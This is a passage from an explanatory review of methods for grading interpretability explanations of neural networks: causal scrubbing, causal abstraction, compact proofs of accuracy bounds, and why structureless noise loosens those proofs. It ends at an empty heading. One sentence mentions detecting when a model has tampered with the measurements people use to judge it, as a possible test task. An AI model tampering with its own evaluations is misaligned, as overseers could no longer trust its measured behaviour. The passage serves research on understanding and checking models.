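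The two methods can therefore give opposite results. Suppose someone claims that L1 and L3 each store all three numbers, and that the network adds the first two numbers from L1 to the third from L3. Causal scrubbing would then swap activations at L1 and L3 only between identical inputs, which changes nothing, so the claim scores 100%. The claim would fail under causal abstraction. If L3's activation in a run on (1, 3, 5) is replaced with its activation from (4, 5, 6), the output should be 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 according to the claim. But if L3 actually holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network outputs 4 + 5 + 5 = 14.

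In other cases causal scrubbing is the stricter test. It works on the unfolded tree, so if a component feeds two others, each can receive that component's activation from a different input. Some hypotheses fail only when activations are mixed this way, so a method that gives each component a single activation per run can miss the failure.

The methods also differ in how they compare outputs. Causal scrubbing compares a network's average performance before and after scrubbing, so it can miss errors that leave the average unchanged. If a network computes sin(x), every label is 0, and scrubbing turns the output into cos(x), the average squared error over a full cycle is one half in both cases, and the scrubbed network would appear to match the original perfectly. Interchange intervention accuracy checks one output at a time and would reveal the difference. Chan and colleagues chose averages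 so that a hypothesis wouldn't have to account for noise in a network's behavior. Otherwise, even a network with random weights, which does nothing interesting, would need a detailed explanation of each output.

### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation may pass even a strict test. To see how often this happens, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1.

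A search for circuits in a small network that computes XOR ran each possible subnetwork on its own, with everything else removed, and found 85 that made no errors. For each of these, there were on average 536 ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations. A second search started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where their intermediate steps could be. It found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. In total, there were more than 45,000 explanations of a network with nine neurons, counting its two inputs and one output, and most of them were incompatible with one another.

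Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These numbers don't transfer directly to causal scrubbing, which Méloux and colleagues didn't run. Their circuit test removes the excluded neurons and checks only the output, and XOR has just four distinct inputs apart from added noise, so the test has few chances to tell two interpretations apart. Causal scrubbing would probably reject many of the 45,000. But it can't separate interpretations that sort the inputs in the same way, and these are common when the dataset is small.

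Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) identify a more general problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Networks often spread a variable across many neurons, so researchers transform the activations into new coordinates before looking for it. They usually allow only linear transformations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the transformation can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm perfectly, under fairly weak assumptions such as that different inputs always produce different activations. In their experiments, with a flexible enough transformation, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, even though the models couldn't do the task.

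Researchers have to limit the transformation, but they have no principled way to decide how much. A linear limit assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always do so. In the experiments, a simpler transformation was enough to reach perfect accuracy as training progressed, so the complexity of the transformation may reveal something about the network that accuracy alone doesn't.

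Causal scrubbing has a similar weakness because researchers can rewrite the network's computational graph. They may insert a complicated transformation followed by its inverse, then state their hypothesis in terms of the values between the two. The score is meaningful only if they use this freedom sparingly.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that explanations aren't unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network, and several may do so equally well. This seems right for the kinds of inputs and interventions that researchers have tested. For other kinds, incompatible explanations may make different predictions, and if they all have perfect scores, the scores give no reason to prefer one of them.

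### Reading a middling score

Most causal scrubbing results are well below 100%, and it is unclear how bad that is. A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, commented under Redwood Research's post that he had been wrong to think "loss explained" had a clear meaning. Explanations of induction and of the parenthesis network were getting numbers like 20% and 50%, and he wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". A result of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but the actual scores could come from explanations that were mostly right except for minor factors or from ones too incomplete to be useful.

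Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as finding inputs that make the network fail or telling apart two mechanisms that produce the same answer. Researchers could still use the scrubbing score as a target when searching for explanations. Similarly, developers train language models to predict text but judge them largely by how well they write and answer questions.

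Another way to make sense of a middling score is to ask what a random explanation would get. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, apply this idea to circuits, using two that someone had written directly into a network's weights and four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers. They first applied three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit and the full model should have about the same chance of outperforming each other.
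- **Independence.** Once the circuit is knocked out, the rest of the model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that was added to it at random.

The hand-written circuits behaved as the tests require. Of the four discovered circuits, the one for induction passed two tests, and the one for completing code documentation passed the minimality test. Removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't show a discrepancy, so a pass is weaker evidence when there are few samples.

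Shi and colleagues then compared each circuit with random ones. They could make the comparison harder by allowing larger random circuits. The discovered circuits fell short of the ideal but were far from random. Causal scrubbing could use a similar baseline. A score of 72% is much more impressive if random hypotheses of the same size and detail typically get 10% than if they get 60%.

In a later review under the same post, Shlegeris was more pessimistic. He still considered causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation accounts for, "by a pretty large margin". But he described its core contribution as negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research a few months later. He believed nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size and doubted anyone would, so measuring faithfulness no longer seemed important to him.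 He recommended that people who work with a model's internals instead test their methods on downstream tasks, such as weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels, or detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to judge it.

A commenter on the review agreed that causal scrubbing usually gives discouraging results, but pointed to some successes on very small models. The commenter had tested published explanations of networks that do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and found that they held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. These results don't contradict Shlegeris, whose claim was about larger models.

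A different commenter, who otherwise liked the method, worried that it is too strict about what counts as a real circuit. The original experiments give some support to both sides. In the induction experiment, the low first score was fair because the hypothesis was missing mechanisms. In the parenthesis network, dozens of independent draws turned a small inaccuracy into a large loss, which fits the worry about strictness better. A researcher can't tell from the score alone which of these has happened.

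### Cost and uptake

Causal scrubbing can also take a lot of compute. The algorithm visits an important node once for every path from it to the output, so the run time can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. For example, an interpretation with 20 layers of two nodes, where each node feeds both nodes in the next layer, has only 40 intermediate nodes but more than a million paths. An ordinary interchange intervention needs only a few runs of the network. Researchers could scrub a random sample of the paths, though it is unclear how strict the test would remain.

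One author guessed that a simpler method would not have been enough. The aim was to give a whole explanation a single number, and the author saw no way to do that without making all the swaps at the same time.

Few researchers have built on the method. Shlegeris thinks this is partly because it is moderately annoying to implement. When someone asked for code, a member of the team advised writing it from scratch because Redwood's own software would probably be more trouble than it was worth. Redwood later released that software. Shlegeris also thinks the field isn't very focused on checking whether its explanations are faithful, and that the team failed to persuade many people that a low score means an explanation is importantly wrong.

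An author of ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically, wrote that causal scrubbing had inspired it. But Shlegeris also says that researchers with an explanation to publish have little incentive to get causal scrubbing working, because it makes their explanations look bad. In his view, it does so because the explanations are bad.

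## Compact proofs of a model's performance

Causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to a hypothesis that treats the whole network as a single node. Jason Gross, who led the work on compact proofs, had such cases in mind when he developed the method, and he told Daniel Filan in the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) that he wanted a measure nobody could game. Compact proofs grade an explanation by the performance it helps prove and by the length of the proof. An explanation that consists of the whole network still gives a correct proof, but the proof is as long as a record of running the network on every input.

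### The theorem and the two parts of its proof

Gross and colleagues prove statements of the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

Here M is the trained network, t is an input, l is the right answer for t, and f scores the network's output against l. In the experiments, the average score is the accuracy.

The proof has two parts, C and Q. C is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. Q is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is at most the network's true average score. Running C on the weights of the trained network M therefore gives a lower bound b = C(M) on M's average score.

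Q is therefore not specific to the trained network. A program that always returns 0 has a valid Q, and so does a program that runs the network on every input. Researchers use what they know about a network to choose C. If they write C for networks that attend to large numbers and then run it on random weights, the result is still a true lower bound, but probably close to zero.

The complete proof consists of Q and a trace of every step C took. Q stays the same size however large the network is, so Gross and colleagues ignore it and define the length of the proof as the amount of computation needed to run C. They report how this amount grows with the size of the network and its input, and estimate the number of arithmetic operations for the networks they trained. Tightness is b divided by the true score.

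Proof length measures the work of checking a proof, and finding the proof may take far more work. Gross told Filan that he doesn't count the time people spend studying a network, or the computation used to train other models to help interpret it.

These proofs are not fully formal. The researchers wrote C as ordinary machine learning code and Q on paper, and they have not checked Q with a proof assistant, software that verifies each step of a proof. Q also concerns exact real numbers, while C ran on a computer that rounds. They leave the rounding error to future work and expect existing methods to handle it.

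*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge interpretability research, describes the same scheme as a verifier program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the network's performance. A tight bound shows that the explanation is accurate, and a run that needs little computation shows that it is simple. Researchers can therefore use compact proofs to compare explanations of the same network, whatever methods produced them.

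### Why a proof assumes the worst

The simplest program C runs the network on every input and counts the right answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but takes about as much computation as a proof reasonably could. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. Other proofs fall between these two and also require no understanding of the network. For example, C can run the network on half of the inputs, count all the others as wrong, and certify about 50%. The bound rises linearly with computation until it reaches the true accuracy. Gross uses this line as a baseline that an explanation has to beat to be useful.

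To beat it, C must handle many inputs at once, so it has only bounds on the network's outputs instead of the exact output for each input. Since Q has to hold for every network, C must use the value within those bounds that is worst for the score.

Suppose the explained part of a network puts the right answer 5 points ahead on every input in a group, and the unexplained part changes that lead by between −3 and +3 points, usually by close to 0. Resampling ablation would typically leave a lead of about 5. A proof has to assume the worst case, a lead of 5 − 3 = 2, so C can still count the whole group as right. If the change could only be proved to lie between −6 and +6, C would have to count the whole group as wrong, even if the network got every input right.

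This makes a proof a pessimal ablation. The researchers can also widen the set of possibilities to make the worst case easier to find. For example, they may combine the worst effect of position on the output with the worst effect of position on attention, though no single ordering of the input produces both. This can only lower the bound, so it remains valid.

### What the networks learned

The test case is the one-head transformer from the opening section that outputs the largest of four numbers. The researchers chose sequences of four because that was the longest length for which the brute-force proof was computationally feasible. They trained each of the 151 copies from a different random seed on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. They interpreted one copy in detail and then confirmed that the others work the same way.

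The network gives its answer at the last position. Its output there is a sum of contributions, and Gross and colleagues collect them in five tables of numbers:

- **Attention by number** (64 × 64): how strongly each possible last number attends to each number in the sequence.
- **Attention by position** (64 × 4): how this changes with the place where a number stands.
- **Copying by number** (64 × 64): what attending to a number adds to the score of each possible answer.
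- **Copying by position** (4 × 64): what the place of the attended number adds.
- **Direct path** (64 × 64): what the last number adds to the answer scores without going through the head.

They examined the first of these with a singular value decomposition, which writes a table as a sum of simple patterns and gives each pattern a size. The largest pattern's size was about 7,800 and the next about 13. In the largest pattern, attention hardly depends on the last number, and the attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in the number attended to. A head turns differences between scores into ratios of attention, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. In the sequence 10, 50, 47, 20, the head gives about 98% of its attention to the 50 and most of the rest to the 47.

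In the copying table, attending to a number such as 50 raises the score of that number as the answer more than the score of any other answer, by about 22 points on average. This fails for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, but that matters only if all four numbers in the sequence are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences. The entries in the two position tables and the direct path are small compared with those in the copying table.

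### Grouping inputs by three numbers

The cubic proof groups inputs by their largest number, their last number and one other number. There are 7,500 sequences that end in 20 and whose largest number, 50, appears exactly once, in one of the first three places. The 50 can go in any of those three places, and each of the other two can hold any of the 50 numbers from 0 to 49, which gives 3 × 50 × 50 sequences.

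C tests only 50 cases from this group, those in which the two free places hold the same number, from two 0s to two 49s. The researchers call such sequences pure, because they contain at most three different numbers, and they prove a theorem that extends the result on pure sequences to mixed ones. The network is correct when every wrong answer's lead over the right answer is negative. By the theorem, a wrong answer's lead on a sequence with 12 and 47 in the free places lies between its lead with two 12s and its lead with two 47s. If the network is right in both pure cases, it must therefore be right in the mixed one.

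If 47 of the 50 pure cases pass, the model is certain to be right on every sequence whose two free places hold only those 47 numbers. That makes 3 × 47 × 47 = 6,627 sequences, and C counts the other 873 in the group as wrong. It does the same for every other group, adds up the certified sequences and divides by 64⁴.

The theorem has to use more than the fact that the head's output, as a weighted average, lies between the smallest and largest of the values it combines. A proof based on that fact alone would have to allow for the head giving all its attention to the worst number in the sequence and none to the 50, which would make the bound 0%. So C keeps the real attention scores of the numbers in each pure sequence and assumes the worst case only for the rest.

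C also assumes the worst about the order of the sequence. For the copying-by-position table, it uses the most harmful position, regardless of where the numbers actually are. For attention, Gross and colleagues prove that the worst order always puts equal numbers together once the positions are sorted by how much attention they attract, so C needs to try only two orders per case. Assuming the worst order loses little accuracy because position has so little effect in these networks.

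Counting the cases in the paper's algorithm gives 178,816, about 94 times fewer than the 16,777,216 inputs. C also computes the five tables once and then looks up entries, so each case needs only a few operations. The paper estimates that C takes 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million, against 2⁴⁷ for brute force. The brute-force estimate looks high because it implies eight million operations per input for a network with 8,320 weights. The paper's formula for how the number of operations grows, which ignores constant factors, gives 2³⁷. Even against that lower figure, the cubic proof would need about 4,000 times fewer operations.

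This reduction in computation lowers the bound on average accuracy from the exact value of 0.9992 to 0.9531. By the paper's estimates, a brute-force proof using the same amount of computation could cover only four inputs.

The strategy is called "cubic" because its computation grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, while the computation for brute force multiplies by 64 with each number added to the sequence. The researchers also trained networks on sequences of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. They applied the same strategy and certified average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, in under two minutes each time. Brute force on sequences of 20 would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, so they estimated the true accuracies by sampling and got 99.5% or above.

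C bounds each group separately, so the researchers can reweight the groups to get a bound for another distribution over the same inputs. They could put most of the weight on a rare kind of input, or ask whether the network fails on any input. Gross told Filan that the strategy would not need to change, but that the bounds might be much worse. C divides its computation evenly, and a group that contributes little to the average under one distribution may determine the result under another.

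### Cheaper proofs from more understanding

A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of the largest number, the last number and a third number, so C can only go through pairs. Each time the researchers drop a triple, they need a fact about the network that makes the resulting loss tolerable.

One such fact is that attention falls off steeply below the largest number. If the others are all well below the largest, it shouldn't matter much which ones they are. So C can group all numbers that are at least a chosen gap below the largest, assume the one with the most harmful copying effect, and pass or fail them together. If a smaller number is closer than the gap, C counts the sequence as wrong without checking it. With a gap of 3, C would count about 12% of all sequences as wrong for this reason alone. A smaller gap excludes fewer sequences, but the grouped numbers can then draw more attention,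 which makes the worst case harder to pass.

C can save more computation because the direct path is weak. Checking exactly whether the last number could change the result would require combining every last number with every largest number and every wrong answer. Instead, C can find the most harmful direct contribution over all last numbers, once for each pair of answers, and use it for every last number. This overstates the harm for most last numbers, but the entries are small, so the error has little effect.

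Taking the worst case of each part separately can still give a very loose bound if two parts depend on the same quantity. Suppose one part adds 10 when the largest number is odd and 0 when it is even, while another subtracts 10 when it is odd and 0 when it is even. The sum is always 0. If C finds the worst value of each part separately, it gets 0 and −10, for a total of −10, which could only occur if the number were odd and even at once. Gross and colleagues avoid this with the "mean+diff trick", which moves the average effect of the shared quantity from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. In the example, both parts become 0 everywhere, and C gets the right total.

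The proofs can also use the dominant pattern in the attention table. C must multiply several weight matrices to compute that table exactly. If one pattern accounts for nearly all of the table, C can use that pattern and bound the remainder without computing it. The bound is often far larger than the remainder itself, for reasons the next section explains.

The researchers combined these devices into 100 sub-cubic strategies, for a total of 102 with the brute-force and cubic proofs. The main ones follow. Bounds are averaged over the 151 networks, and the other figures are rounded to the nearest power of 2.

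| Proof | Proved accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, attention table reduced to its main patterns | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| As above, with the direct path reduced as well | 0.610 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Attention table never multiplied out, even for the remainder | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

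The mean+diff trick doubles the bound with no noticeable increase in computation, because some contributions hardly vary with one of the quantities they depend on. The other sub-cubic variants don't save operations at this size, and reducing the attention table even takes slightly more. Their advantage is that the number of operations would grow more slowly in a larger network, but their bounds are much looser. The proofs in the table that need the least computation certify less than a third of the networks' actual accuracy.

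### Unexplained dimensionality

Gross and colleagues compare how much understanding different proofs contain by measuring each proof's unexplained dimensionality, the number of free parameters someone would still need to describe the network's behavior fully if the proof's structural assumptions were correct. To calculate it, they treat each part of the network that the proof doesn't analyze as a lookup table and add up the number of entries in these tables.

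The brute-force proof assumes no structure. Its lookup table has 64 answer scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, which makes 64⁵ = 2³⁰ entries. The cubic proof assumes that the output is built from the five tables, but not that the tables contain any pattern. The five tables have 12,800 entries in total, or about 2¹⁴. A proof that also assumes that one pattern accounts for the attention table needs even fewer numbers, because it no longer needs a separate one for each pair of tokens.

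The network has only 8,320 weights, so the cubic proof leaves more numbers unexplained than the network contains. This is possible because the measure concerns the computation over all inputs, which the proof shortens, rather than the description of the network. Gross stressed this distinction when speaking to Filan. If a network finds the largest number perfectly, its shortest description is "it outputs the largest number", which describes what the network does but not how its particular weights do it. A proof has to connect the claim to the weights, so C must at least read them.

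Across the 102 strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, and it shouldn't be treated as stronger evidence than that. It comes mainly from the large gaps between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic group. Among the sub-cubic proofs in the table, the number of unexplained dimensions varies only between 2¹² and 2¹³ and the number of operations between 2²¹ and 2²², and the two don't increase together. Some of the correlation also follows from the definitions. C has to compute or at least account for every entry in an unanalyzed table, so a proof with smaller tables will usually be shorter, regardless of how well anyone understands the model.

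### Whether a short proof needs insight

The researchers claim that compact proofs both require and provide mechanistic understanding. Gross put it more strongly to Filan, calling the search for reasonably short proofs "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody can do it without understanding the network.

The evidence that short proofs require understanding is partly qualitative. The researchers never found a way to bound the copying table with little computation and always had to multiply it out. They connect this with their inability to explain how the network copies 64 different numbers so reliably when it passes them through vectors with only 32 entries. Gross reported a similar pattern from later work on networks that do modular addition. Whenever he got stuck shortening a proof, he looked more closely and found that he hadn't understood that part of the network.

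Comparing the 151 networks gives better evidence, because it holds the proof strategy fixed. Some sub-cubic proofs rely on the attention table having a single dominant pattern, and they give tighter bounds for the networks where this description is more accurate. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio between the sizes of the two largest patterns accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness (R² = 0.41). For longer sequences or a larger range of numbers, the figure is between 22% and 42%. Every network in the comparison gets a proof of the same length, so the differences in tightness must come from how well the explanation and the proof's other assumptions fit each network.

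If one pools all the strategies, the relation reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. The researchers recognize this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data. It arises because people use more understanding to write shorter proofs, and shorter proofs have worse bounds. The bounds of two proofs are therefore comparable only if the proofs are of similar length.

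None of this shows that a short proof without insight is impossible, and no theorem rules one out. Gross and colleagues wrote all 102 strategies themselves. One is brute force, and the others start from the division into paths, 100 of them as variants of a single scheme. Nobody looked for a short proof that didn't rely on their interpretation, so the sample couldn't have included one.

The cubic proof is closer to an exception than the claim suggests. It reduces the computation by a factor of thousands or more, yet Gross told Filan that it needs only one insight, that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. The proof doesn't depend on knowing that this is the largest number or that attention rises steadily with size, because C finds the relevant entries in the tables. Most of the reduction comes from the division into paths and the theorem on pure sequences, which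 hold for every transformer of this kind, including an untrained one. Some knowledge of the trained network still matters, since C would return a poor bound if the head spread its attention evenly. But someone could run this proof, obtain a bound of 95%, and know very little about what the network had learned.

Because the standard doesn't count the work of finding a proof, a short proof may not be one that people can understand. An automated search might produce a program C full of constants that nobody can interpret, together with a valid Q, and this would be a good compact proof by both measures. One could say that such a proof contains understanding because it handles many inputs together for a correct reason. In that sense, the claim that short proofs contain understanding is nearly true by definition, at least for proofs that beat the baseline, but a person might still learn nothing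 from them. Gross hopes that people could read a sufficiently short proof, or use an automated process to translate it back into intuition.

There is less evidence that compact proofs provide understanding. The example Gross and colleagues give is about the direct path. When they replaced each row of the path's table with the average of all the rows, the bound hardly changed, which shows that the direct contribution depends very little on the last number. The proof gave a reason to believe this, but it is a small fact about the network, and the researchers list among the limitations of their work that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

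## Why unexplained noise loosens the proofs

Parts of the four-number network that hardly affect its answers make the accuracy bounds in the shorter proofs about it much weaker. The clearest example is the attention-by-number table, whose largest component has a size of about 7,800, while the next is only about 13. Gross and colleagues call the rest of the table structureless noise, meaning small leftover terms with no known pattern. The shorter proofs greatly overestimate how much this noise could reduce accuracy.

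### Leftovers that could line up

The attention table has to be computed by multiplying four smaller matrices: one turns the last number into a vector of 32 entries, two belong to the head, and one turns the attended number into a vector. This is easy with a vocabulary of 64 numbers. With 50,000 tokens and vectors of 768 entries, roughly the size of GPT-2 small, a single table would take about two trillion multiplications. Gross and colleagues therefore also tried proofs that skip this step. They split each matrix into its dominant pattern and a small leftover, then bounded the leftovers' combined effect.

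Suppose the entries in the four leftovers all have the same small size and their signs follow no pattern. Each entry in the product of the leftovers is then a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms of equal size. If the signs are effectively random, most of the terms cancel, and the sum is typically about 181 times the size of one term. A proof can't assume the signs are random. Unless it shows that the terms can't all have the same sign, its bound must allow for a sum 32,768 times the size of one term, which is 181 times the typical value. Each additional matrix of this width would widen the gap by another factor of 5.7.

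In slides for NeurIPS 2024, Gross and colleagues gave figures for one such product of four matrices. They measured the error by the largest difference between two entries in the same row, because a head's attention depends only on such differences. The exact value was about 1.8. Applying a bound to part of the product gave 5.7, and applying it at every multiplication gave about 97, more than fifty times the exact value.

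The "max row diff" trick loosens the bound because it ignores cancellation between rows. Each row of a product AB is a sum of the rows of B, weighted by entries of A. To avoid computing the sum, the trick takes the largest difference within each row of B, multiplies it by the absolute value of the weight, and adds up the results. If the weights are 1 and −1 and both rows of B are (3, 0), the rows cancel and the true difference is 0, but the bound is 3 + 3 = 6. Applying the trick again at the next matrix ignores more cancellation. This is why the average certified accuracy falls from 0.675 to 0.316 when a proof never multiplies out the attention table.

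The max row diff trick is still much better than the obvious alternative, which bounds the leftover by the size of its largest remaining pattern. That size is a total over the whole table. In a 64 × 64 table, a pattern of size 64 could have 1 in every entry, or 64 in one entry and 0 in the others, and a proof that uses only the size has to allow for the second case. Bounding the direct path's leftover this way certified an accuracy of 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, while the max row diff trick certified 0.633. For the attention table, the trick raised the certified accuracy from 0.284 to 0.675.

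The mean+diff trick raised the sub-cubic proof's bound from 0.35 to 0.70, but only because the researchers knew that two parts of the network depended on the same quantity. The only known comparable relation among the leftovers of the four matrices is the one that appears when they are multiplied out.

### The same problem in other small networks

The four-number network has no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended compact proofs to a network whose MLP does most of the computation. The network adds two whole numbers modulo 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had established what the MLP computes, but only by running it on every pair of inputs.

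Yip and colleagues found that the MLP's 512 neurons together approximate an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the total area for a candidate answer c is close to (2/3)cos(k(a + b − c)), where k is one of a few frequencies the network has learned. This is largest when c is the correct sum of a and b. To bound the MLP's error, a proof therefore only needs to bound the difference between the total area of the rectangles and the area under a curve whose slope never exceeds 2. This bound depends on the widths and positions of the rectangles, not on a, b or c, so the proof doesn't need to run the MLP on all 3,481 pairs, and its computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

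The MLP's actual error was between 3% and 5% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the proved bounds were between 48% and 70%. A bound of 100% or more would be useless, so these are informative, but they are at least ten times too loose. The reason is again cancellation. Where the rectangles cover one stretch of the curve too thickly and the next too thinly, the two errors partly offset each other, and the researchers don't know how to calculate this with little compute. These figures describe how well the MLP matches the integral and are not bounds on the network's accuracy.

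*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proves accuracy bounds for networks that learn to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 input pairs. The proof first builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is so symmetric that the correct answer outscores the next-highest answer by the same margin on every input, so one run is enough to check it. The proof then bounds how far the real network's outputs can be from the ideal ones, and counts an input as correct if the margin is larger than this bound.

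The check took 0.75 seconds, against 2.20 seconds for brute force. The researchers trained 100 networks and certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, but the average bound was only 50.4% because most of the others had bounds close to 0%. On inspection, a different 45 networks departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. The average bound for the other 55 networks was 91.7%, so the bounds for the departing networks must have averaged about zero.

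An older explanation of the same networks, which groups the inputs differently, gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation, because the older explanation contains correct observations and they may have been too pessimistic in turning it into a proof. A tight bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose one may come from a bad explanation, a crude bounding method, or harmless noise.

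### The cost at scale

Brute force is an option for all of these networks. Gross told Filan that checking every input takes about a minute for the four-number network, and that with 20 numbers it would take roughly as long as training GPT-4. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible texts of 100 tokens. Checking 10²⁰ of them would certify an accuracy of at most 10⁻⁴⁵⁰, so nearly all of the bound would have to come from the explanation.

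The record of running a model once over a fixed dataset, such as its training text, is a proof of the model's loss on that data. For the training text, this run takes less compute than training did. But the proof doesn't cover any other text, and people want an explanation of a model largely for inputs nobody has tried.

Depth is a much bigger obstacle than vocabulary size. By the formula in Gross and colleagues' paper, the cubic proof for a one-layer network with 50,000 tokens and sequences of 100 would take about 10¹⁸ operations, ignoring constant factors, which is within reach of present hardware. But GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Information can pass through any one head in a layer or skip the layer, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, routes through the heads alone. The cubic proof handles a network with only two routes, one through its single head and one that skips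 it. A proof for GPT-2 small would have to group its routes, and the MLPs between them, and then bound whatever the grouping left out.

### ARC's case against guarantees

ARC helped to fund the work on compact proofs but considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. Its argument has four steps:

1. A proof must account for every way in which parts of a network could interact, including interactions that are incidental to the behavior.
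2. Each interaction that the explanation doesn't cover becomes an error term, and the proof must use the worst value this term could take.
3. The way to avoid the worst value is to prove that the term has no harmful structure, and it is hard to prove that structure is absent.
4. As the explanation gets shorter relative to the network, the error terms therefore loosen the bound until it says nothing.

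The first two steps follow from what a proof is. In ARC's example, an image-recognition network has a neuron that detects curves and feeds a later neuron that also detects curves. Researchers look at the weights between the two and conclude that the first drives the second. To prove this, they would also have to rule out any other neuron that responds to the same curves and cancels the signal. No one has seen such a neuron, and most researchers reasonably assume that there isn't one, but a proof can't rely on that assumption.

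ARC supports the third step with cases from outside machine learning. Mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π because they see no reason for it not to, but nobody has proved it. The Collatz conjecture says that you always reach 1 if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. It also seems to hold because there is no apparent reason for it to fail, and it is also unproved. Cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data, produce outputs that look random, and proving that they behave this way also seems infeasible.

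The claims about π and Collatz cover infinitely many numbers, so no amount of checking can prove them. But a network's accuracy on texts of limited length involves finitely many inputs, so a proof of it always exists, and the only question is how long the shortest one is. Hash functions are a better comparison for networks, because the difficulty there is that nobody knows a shortcut to running the function. ARC's argument therefore supports a narrower claim, that there may be no short proof that a network's noise is harmless. That would be enough to defeat compact proofs, which have to be short. Gross and colleagues similarly speculate that in many cases there is no short, readable reason why errors fail to build up across layers.

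All of these objects are also fixed in advance, so nobody can change π, for example, to make it easier to prove things about. But mathematicians have proved that each digit occurs a tenth of the time in 0.123456789101112…, a number constructed by writing the whole numbers in order. Similarly, a developer who wants a guarantee has some choice about which network to prove it for.

### Ways around the noise

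Gross and colleagues propose estimating the noise's typical effect instead of its worst case. In the example of the 32,768 terms, this means using 181 instead of 32,768. ARC's own estimate for the four-number network, which approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, comes much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs do. But this reply accepts ARC's conclusion, because the result is no longer a guarantee. It will be wrong when the terms line up, which training might cause if lining up lowered the loss. The next section discusses this approach.

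Random sampling can keep more of the guarantee. One standard method multiplies the leftover table by a list of random +1s and −1s, passing the list through the four matrices one at a time to avoid building the table. The squared length of the result equals, on average, the sum of the squares of the table's entries, so a few repetitions give a good estimate of the typical size of an entry after cancellation. Because the check supplies the randomness, the method works even if the noise has hidden structure. It can miss a few large entries, but at most 1% of entries can be more than ten times the typical size, and a bound on average accuracy can tolerate that.

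Gross and colleagues list sampling among the possible fixes for compounding errors. But someone who accepts a small chance of error can run the network on 10,000 random inputs and, with 95% confidence, estimate its accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points without any explanation. Sampling the noise is therefore useful for grading explanations, or for studying interesting failures that are too rare to turn up among random inputs. In the second case, the few large entries in the noise that sampling can miss may be the ones that matter.

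The last option is to change the network. Gross told Filan in March 2025 that he was advising projects to fine-tune networks so that the noise shrinks until a proof can handle it. This should be easiest for noise that serves no purpose in the network. But some of the noise in one computation is the useful output of another, and training it away would damage the network. Large networks store many features as directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, so they interfere only slightly. Random directions in a space with many dimensions nearly always have this property, but proving it for a particular set requires comparing every pair, and finding a substantially faster method would mean solving open problems in computer science.

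Gross suggests replacing directions that happen to work with directions chosen systematically, so that a short argument covers all the pairs at once. This is like replacing π with 0.123456789101112…. He said he had not yet met anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle, but he gave no example of a network rebuilt in this way, and it is unclear how much performance a network would lose.

### Attempts on larger models

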